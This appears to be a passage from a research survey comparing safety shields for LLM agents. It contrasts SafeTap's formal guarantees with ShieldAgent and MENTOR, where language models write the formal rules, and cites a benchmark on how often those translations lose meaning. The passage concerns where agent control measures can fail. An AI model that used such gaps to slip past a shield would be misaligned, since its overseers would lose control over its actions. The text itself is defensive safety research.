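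SafeTap's guarantee covers every future input that satisfies the assumptions, at least for the safety rules. SafeTap also avoids a source of error in ShieldAgent and MENTOR, which use language models to write the formal rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Anand and colleagues test their translated rules on example runs and revise them when the results disagree with the manual, but acknowledge that this does not prove the translation correct. A mistranslation in SafeTap can produce the wrong action, but it cannot change the shield's rules.
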